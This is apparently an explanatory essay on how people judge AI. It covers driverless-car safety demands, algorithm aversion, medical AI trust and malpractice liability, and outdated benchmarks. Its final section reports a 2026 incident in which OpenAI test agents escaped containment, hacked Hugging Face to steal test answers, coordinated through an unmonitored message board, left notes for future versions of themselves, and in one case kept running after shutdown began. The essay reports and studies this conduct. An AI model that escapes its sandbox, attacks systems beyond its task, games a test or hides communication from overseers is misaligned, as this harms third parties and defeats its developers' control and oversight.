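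The legal and practical objections are stronger. Colin Gavaghan, a law professor, told Scimex that favouring people by sex or income would be hard to reconcile with discrimination law. Age is also a protected category, and a rule that favoured children would need an age at which a child's life starts to count for less. Mary-Anne Williams, a technology researcher, noted that a car may not be able to identify someone whose back is turned to its cameras.

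In 2017, a German government ethics commission issued rules on ranking victims. As Awad and colleagues describe them, rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age. Rule 9 leaves open whether manufacturers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. But it states that those who create the risk "must not sacrifice non-involved parties", which *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* takes to mean that a car should not sacrifice pedestrians to save its occupants. The rules would therefore forbid most of the rankings in the Moral Machine, but they don't specify how many seconds a car should wait to avoid a small risk to a cyclist.

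### How much safety people ask for

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how safe a driverless taxi would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The German commission had also wanted driverless cars to be demonstrably safer than human drivers before they were introduced, but did not specify by how much.

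People's opinions of their own driving partly explain these demands. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. In a second survey, the median participant claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded a safer car, which is reasonable if the rating is correct. The average crash rate includes crashes by drunk or half-asleep drivers, so a careful, sober driver may gain nothing from a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

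Shariff and colleagues also found that people were generally less willing to ride in a driverless car than with an equally safe human driver, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In another experiment, they taught some participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants then rated their own driving lower and demanded less safety from human taxi drivers, but the safety they demanded from driverless cars did not detectably change. Overconfidence may therefore not cause the high demands on driverless cars, even though the two are correlated.

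All these answers were about hypothetical taxis. Some people who set a high threshold in a survey may drop it after a friend has taken a few uneventful rides.

### How the cars compare with human drivers

The best independent evidence concerns Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

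The researchers had to judge which incidents to count in the comparison, because companies must report many minor ones that a driver would never mention to the police. They read descriptions of the incidents and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, 37% below the human rate.

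The advantage also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. A national average would do little to reassure people in a city where the cars do worse.

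Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271 million miles according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). In September 2026, the company claimed that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (*Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, Slashdot, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia reports that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises some caution about the method. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, Carscoops, 2026).

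The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/*n*. Even 271 million miles without a death would put that limit at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, barely low enough to show that the cars are no deadlier than average drivers. None of these figures apply to other companies' cars, or to systems such as Tesla's Autopilot that a human must supervise.

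### The price of waiting

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year when people do all the driving. Driverless cars would take over a fifth of the driving as soon as the government allowed them, and every mile is equally dangerous. The government can allow today's cars now, or wait ten years for cars with a death rate 90% below that of human drivers. Those better cars will arrive on the same date either way. Allowing today's cars then saves this many lives each year:

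40,000 × 0.2 × reduction in the death rate

| Death rate of today's cars compared with human drivers | Result of allowing them ten years earlier |
|---|---|
| 10% lower | 8,000 fewer deaths |
| 80% lower | 64,000 fewer deaths |
| 10% higher | 8,000 more deaths |

A public backlash could change the result if crashes by today's cars made people wary enough to delay adopting the better ones, which would save 7,200 lives a year. A delay of about 13 months would cancel the gain in the first row, and a delay of almost nine years would cancel the gain in the second.

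Shariff and colleagues cite a more detailed model by the research organisation RAND, which also supports early introduction. RAND estimates that allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is partly because cars on the road collect data that help engineers improve them, an effect the simple example leaves out.

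When driverless cars were barely safer than human drivers, a strict safety threshold led to relatively few avoidable deaths and protected people in case the cars' safety had been overestimated. If Waymo's reduction in injuries extends to deaths, waiting for near-perfect cars would now lead to far more avoidable deaths.

### The case for being strict

The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 of each. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but deaths among pedestrians, who may never have wanted the cars, would rise by a third. Waymo's figures instead show the biggest improvement for pedestrians and cyclists. A regulator should still ask every company for separate figures for each group, because another company might weigh the risks differently.

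Driverless cars can also fail together. A human driver who misreads a temporary road sign affects one car, but a faulty software update could make thousands of cars misread it on the same morning. A good record over 271 million miles gives limited assurance that this won't happen, because the cars drove many of those miles with older software.

These are good reasons for regulators to let fleets grow in stages, require tests after major updates and keep the power to take cars off the road quickly. They are weaker reasons for banning the cars until they are 90% safer than human drivers, because a car that met that standard could still receive a bad update later.

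### How much of the demand comes from imagined moral choice?

Only part of the demand for safety is specific to machines. In the last experiment by Shariff and colleagues, participants on average wanted a driverless taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. These figures are 29 and 18 points above the median driver, so at most 11 points could be due to the car being a machine. Half of the participants had been given the lesson about overconfidence, and the gap would probably have been smaller without it.

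Imagined moral choices explain at most part of those 11 points. Other explanations include passengers' lack of control and the sense of betrayal people feel when a safety product causes harm. Shariff and colleagues cite research by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. A company that sells its car as a safety device may face the same reaction when the car kills someone, even if nobody thinks the car chose its victim.

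Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether thinking about moral dilemmas makes people see driverless cars as less safe. Among 264 Americans who had never heard of the dilemmas, half read three of them before giving their views on the cars, and half read them afterwards. Perceived safety hardly differed between the groups, with a Bayes factor of 7.4 in favour of no effect. The evidence also favoured no effect on fear or on willingness to buy, and was inconclusive on excitement. The researchers had an interest in finding no effect, because critics had suggested that studies like theirs might frighten the public. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so the result is reasonable evidence against a large effect, though not against a small one.

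Information about crashes seems to matter more. Tolmeijer and colleagues gave participants a series of descriptions of driverless cars and asked how likely they were to use each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.38 when the descriptions covered crashes, and rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they covered the cars' benefits and compared their crashes with those of human drivers. Everyone saw the descriptions in the same order, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

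Imagining that cars make moral choices therefore probably explains only a small part of the safety that people demand. Such choices could matter much more if they became official policy. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people were far less willing to buy a car if the law required it to sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. Most of them could expect never to be in such a crash, but they would know about the rule whenever they used the car.

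## When do people deny AI systems abilities they have, and at what cost?

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but many people would still rather ride with a human. This kind of algorithm aversion often occurs alongside underattribution, which means denying that a system has an ability it does have. However, a person can also accept that a machine is better at a task and still want a human to do it.

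### Losing faith in a machine after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well past applicants had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the paid round, each participant saw the model's accuracy over 15 forecasts, their own accuracy, both, or neither. They all then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

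People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in this task and nearly twice as large in another, about airline traffic. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five studies, participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had watched it beat the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

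Denying the model's ability only partly explains why participants bet on the human, since most of those who were equally confident in both still bet on the human.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged people's guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

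weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore raise the guess to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

These results conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes and were comparing it with other people rather than with themselves. When the researchers had participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Logg and colleagues also point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human.

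Even the people who appreciated the algorithm probably used it too little. Advice from one random stranger should usually get a weight of about 0.5, and an average of several hundred guesses deserves more. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Regulators, who are often experts too, may make the same mistake.

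### What the reviews found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it.

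The effect size *d* was 0.27 for the preference for AI and 0.50 for the preference for humans. *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.50 means a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review of consumer research, found a smaller average aversion of 0.21. The aversion was weaker in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years. The two reviews' results differ on robots. Robots drew the most negative reactions in the consumer research, but Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated them more than disembodied algorithms. A third review, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), also found that an AI's capability affects whether people accept it.

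People who prefer a human to an AI are mistaken about ability if they think the AI is less capable than it is, but they can also have other reasons for their preference.

### Objecting to a machine's authority

Some objections to AI decisions have little to do with their results. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) told some participants that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and others that a computer program would. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, averaging 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. Further studies found the same aversion in parole, medical and military decisions, and linked it to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

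People still objected when they read that the machine's decision had turned out well, and describing the machine as more able to feel did not reduce their objections. They objected less when the machine was limited to giving advice, or when the researchers stressed its expertise and made the advantage obvious.

A person who objects to a good decision because a machine made it may accept that the machine can produce good outcomes but deny that it has the authority to decide. Evidence that irrelevant details can change a language model's moral verdicts gives her some support. But a patient's reasonable belief that no machine should decide whether to stop her treatment gives her no reason to doubt a machine's reading of her scan.

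### Patients who want a human doctor

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered people a free diagnosis of their stress levels. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40% signed up if a human would make the diagnosis and 26% if a computer would, although both groups read the same information about accuracy. Longoni and colleagues attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that AI will overlook a patient's unusual characteristics. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

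Researchers disagreed about how strong this resistance is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the experiments. They found that people preferred the AI when it was more accurate than the human, with average ratings from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that better performance can outweigh the resistance. They added that when people had to trade off provider, accuracy and price in an experiment, the type of provider mattered most, closely followed by accuracy. But accuracy varied only from 81% to 87% in that experiment, and it would probably have mattered more if the range had been wider.

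Newer experiments suggest that doctors can lose patients' trust merely by using AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) described the same doctor to 1,762 Americans and varied only what they said about AI.

| What participants read about the doctor | Intention to seek the doctor's help (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
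| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

These differences are large, but the descriptions gave ChatGPT as the example of AI. In June 2024, when the experiment ran, a patient could reasonably worry about a doctor who relied on a general chatbot that sometimes invented facts. The results may not apply to software that a hospital has tested for one purpose. The differences were also smaller among people who used AI often.

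Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, found much smaller effects in Germany, using realistic stories about visits to an eye doctor. Trust averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of an image and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, suggesting a diagnosis did not reduce trust if the doctor had examined the images before seeing the AI's output.

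People may also hold AI to a standard of explanation that doctors don't meet. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that patients resist algorithms partly because they see them as black boxes, while overestimating how well they understand a human doctor's reasoning. By contrast, PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes research in which people trusted an AI's medical advice despite its low accuracy.

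### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of breast cancer screening shows what patients could lose by refusing AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which is the usual practice. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

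| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Among 1,000 women with breast cancer who attended screening, radiologists using AI would find about 67 more of the cancers than radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Those using AI also had less reading to do. Some of the additional cancers might never have become dangerous, which is a problem with all screening, but the improvement was only in invasive cancers, which have already spread into surrounding tissue.

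Cancers found between screenings matter because they include those the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more), so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. It did show what the researchers had set out to show, that AI would not increase these cancers by 20% or more. The trial did not test the software without radiologists.

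### Judging doctors who disagree with AI

The risk of being sued when a patient is harmed gives doctors reasons to use AI too much or too little. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a fear among legal scholars that malpractice law will lead doctors to ignore good advice from AI. The law tends to protect a doctor who gives standard care, so her safest course is to use AI only to confirm what she already planned. As AI improves, its advice will differ from her plan more often, and she will ignore more good advice.

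*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor's decision to follow or reject AI advice. In the experiment, 2,000 Americans read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. The participants included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

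| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

These results give little support to the scholars' fear. Rejecting unusual advice in favour of the standard dose did not protect the doctor, and in the first experiment it was rated slightly worse than giving five times the dose. Most clearly, doctors were rated badly for overruling AI that recommended standard care, but the penalty fell from 1.90 points in the first American experiment to 0.71 in the second. Tacconelli and colleagues are right that the pattern held up, though the smaller gap gives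 doctors less reason to defer to the AI.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) presented more than 1,300 people with mock lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw the radiologist as more culpable if AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein thinks such a radiologist could be worse off than one who missed the same thing without AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were more lenient if the AI had also missed the abnormality, or if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

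Error rates matter because jurors see only the cases that went badly. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 heads, 100 of which have a brain bleed. Its AI flags 90 of the bleeds and 5% of the 9,900 healthy scans, or 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged scans, about 15%, show a bleed, so a radiologist has to overrule most flags to do the job well. A juror who hears only that "the AI found it and the doctor ignored it" would not guess that. AJMC (2026) reports a suggestion that patients may expect too much of AI, which would also make a doctor who contradicts it look worse.

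If radiologists protected themselves by no longer overruling the AI, those 495 healthy patients would face needless tests. Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure to go along with the AI, since a mistake made after contradicting it will count against them. A hospital could also respond by not buying the software, since jurors may be more forgiving of a miss when no AI was involved. Its patients would then lose the benefit of anything the AI would have caught. Going without the software may also become riskier with time. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use AI once it is part of normal care.

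These experiments measure jurors' reactions, so they can't show how doctors will behave. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a British evaluation of software for chest X-rays, found that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the AI at first but soon became comfortable overruling it.

Having radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may ease the pressure. In a later experiment described by Penn State, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The experiment changed both the order and the number of readings, so either could explain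 the result. In the experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, reading first also preserved patients' trust. But a second reading takes time, and part of the benefit in the Swedish trial was that radiologists had less to read.

### Evidence that has gone out of date

People can also underestimate AI by relying on outdated evidence. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best score on the full set of questions was 8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, which may account for some of the rise. Still, an official who relied on the 2025 result in late 2026 would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

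Normal research schedules make it easy to deny AI systems abilities they have. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024 and published in September 2026. A delay like that could make the main finding of a study of AI abilities obsolete by the time it is published, though it would do limited damage to a study of how people judge doctors.

A recent test score can also lead people to overestimate what a model can do. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts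 and had trouble identifying the key findings.

Both results can be true, because exam questions have definite answers, while much of Epoch's work requires someone to decide what is worth saying. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful, since two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A regulator who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job needs a recent test of that job, with the tools the system will have when it is used.

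### Acting on ability without assuming intention

Suppose a bank lets its chatbot move money between accounts. Even if a regulator is right that the chatbot has no goals and no sense of fairness, the chatbot needs more supervision than a calculator, because it can send money to the wrong place without any bad intention. If it makes 10,000 transfers a day and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account, ten transfers go wrong every day. A thief who found the right wording might also get it to send him money.

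The regulator can deal with both risks without deciding what the chatbot is. She can require the bank to cap the size of transfers, have a person approve unusual ones, and repeat its tests whenever the model or its tools change. Regulators can also justify allowing a system in the same way. Cancer screening software doesn't intend to save anyone, but a health authority can approve it because radiologists find more cancers with it.

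Failing an employer's standard is poor evidence that a system is safe. An employer needs good work nearly every time, but a criminal may need to succeed only once. If an AI system can break into a bank's network in one attempt out of 20, and a criminal can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A regulator who heard only that the system fails 95% of the time might decide to leave it alone. She also needs to know how many attempts it can make before somebody notices.

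## Did calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" misdirect the 2026 investigations?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to a test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that should have kept the agents off the open internet, but they got out. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

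Journalists and politicians soon called the agents "rogue". Some critics think the word encourages investigators to study the agents when they should be studying the company's managers. Several of the investigators' letters to OpenAI are public, so readers can check what the investigators asked for.

### Who used the word

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to "extreme lengths" to do so. A day later, the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue", in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's statement or in DW's quotation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who spoke of "a significant security incident".

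OpenAI's longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't use "rogue" either. It calls the agents' actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks and warns of dangerous actions "that no human directed". That last phrase may be accurate, but it could have the effect critics fear, because readers who learn that no human directed the attack may not ask which humans had reduced the safeguards. OpenAI does admit in the same account that it missed early warnings.

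Politicians and some of OpenAI's opponents used "rogue" freely, so people who use the word evidently don't always mean that the company is innocent. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) hosted an open letter to Congress, dated 29 July, that traced the incident to "decisions OpenAI made". Yet its press release calling for a congressional investigation referred to the "OpenAI Rogue AI Incident".

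In September, the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* had earlier announced similar guidance against attributing human characteristics to AI or using gendered pronouns for it.

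The Associated Press accepts some words that suggest independence. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the May 2026 edition describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. A journalist following the guidance could therefore write that the agents acted autonomously, as long as she also explained what OpenAI was using them for.

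### What investigators asked for

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. They also asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show it could run them safely. Their letter never calls the agents "rogue", but it uses the language of motive, describing a hack "intended to steal an answer key".

Six of the 11 categories are about the company. They cover how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, its internal reviews and public statements, its use of such tests, its safety policies, any concerns or complaints about safeguards, and the staff involved. Four are about the intrusion, the unreleased model or similar incidents. The remaining category concerns both, since it covers notes that an agent had left "apparently for future versions of itself" and any response by OpenAI. The Next Web's *15 states want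 every record of the OpenAI agent* put those notes in its headline, which on its own gave readers a poor idea of what the states wanted.

Individual states went further. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August as part of an investigation into what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Connecticut's attorney general said his state would join a multistate investigation, according to NHPR's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026). California, Montana and Florida have also opened inquiries or gone to court.

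Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in early September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. He sent 16 questions and requested documents about the incident and OpenAI's policies and procedures. He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. His investigation also covers claims that AI could kill everyone, but OpenAI's records from July may contain little evidence relevant to those claims.

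Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent a letter of his own on 9 September. He used the word "rogue" eight times and described the agents as worried about being caught. But five of his seven questions are entirely about the company:

- whether it restricted what outside investigators could see
- how it had assessed technical changes that might make its next model harder to monitor
- why it released that model anyway
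- when it learned that agents were using other websites, and why it did not disclose this
- what its Safety and Security Committee knew and recommended

Another question asks for a list of incidents in which agents escaped containment. The last asks which websites the agents used and how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages there.

House members took a similar approach. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar raised "potential negligence on the part of OpenAI", and Andy Ogles (2026), who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, wanted to know how companies could make their testing environments more secure.

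The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC also plans to make executives testify. Marketing materials are useful mainly for comparing what a company promised with what it did, so at least this request is clearly about the company.

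### Why start with management?

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should begin with the decisions of the people who developed and deployed the system. Their essay draws on a report they published at Princeton University, which treats the incident as a set of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They use OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct what happened:

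| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it should not have had |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led researchers to the message board, but staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal system |
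| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after making partial fixes |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models in stages and found the last one still running on 29 July |

On this account, OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the breach and restarted the tests three days before it. OpenAI's August account agrees on the main points but dates the team's observation only to "late May" and gives no date for the restart. It adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the message board. If so, the people who allowed the tests to resume may not have knowingly taken the risk. But that would mean OpenAI had no reliable way to get a serious warning to the people who needed it, which is also a management failure.

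OpenAI's later tests support this argument even more strongly. When its researchers gave the models ChatGPT's normal instructions and software controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Neither protection was in place during the July tests. Investigators can ask who left these protections out, and why, without understanding an agent's motives.

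According to the essay, an inquiry focused on the models could help a company present the incident as something nobody could have anticipated. OpenAI could then argue in a negligence case that the harm was unforeseeable, and the word "rogue" would help it most if it made the attack seem unexpected. The warnings in May and June are good evidence that the attack could have been foreseen.

Salvaggio objects more broadly to explaining models only by their intentions. His example is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who thought the agents broke into Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how OpenAI would grade them. Coxon also believes that competition is leading AI companies to abandon safety, but Salvaggio points out that Coxon treats the model as an independent actor and doesn't ask how that competition shaped it. Salvaggio has the same objection to the industry's saying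 that AI systems are "grown, not built", which he thinks lets companies present a model as a "system from nowhere", with no history of decisions behind it.

Salvaggio says that the industry rejects design-based explanations outright. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August account, much of which traces the agents' behaviour to training methods, unsolvable test questions and missing safeguards. A company may have its own reasons for preferring a technical explanation to one that names managers.

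### What the models' behaviour can tell a regulator

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues go further, writing that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is true in the sense that people chose the training methods and ran the tests, but people can make a decision without knowing what it will produce. No one at OpenAI designed the message board. The company believes that the habit of unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to cooperate on legitimate tasks. Its researchers reviewed one training run and found that this habit had become more common as training went on, as had probing for hidden files and the system's limits. Training then reinforced some of the probing.

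The August account also describes what set off the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. A regulator who read only managers' emails about the restart would learn none of this, and would have no reason to ask whether other companies were training agents on impossible tasks without rewarding them for stopping.

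Describing agents in terms of beliefs and goals can also help explain their behavior. Many agents continued to attack Hugging Face for days after they had found the correct answer. Some had read about the test online and concluded that they also had to find the answer by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra work could not improve their scores. An engineer would struggle to explain why they kept going without knowing what they "believed" about the scoring, whether or not they have beliefs in any deeper sense.

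Policy researchers have argued that such tendencies are evidence governments need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls the breach a "clear warning shot" that developers have trouble controlling and containing their systems. It expects more significant incidents as capable models meet gaps in control. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes a growing imbalance between what AI systems can do and how reliably people can control them, and notes that OpenAI employees have reported other worrying behaviour by models.

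A regulator who holds this view can still be strict with companies. IAPS points out that no federal rule requires developers to report on models they use only internally, or on incidents involving those models, and it wants better ways for companies to share this information with the government. A reporting rule would apply to companies, but its purpose would be to reveal how models behave.

A tendency can remain dangerous even if managers do everything they should. Suppose that 20% of test runs without safeguards would lead to an attempted break-in, and that safeguards cut this by a factor of 100, to 0.2%. If a company then carries out 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one attempt is:

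1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

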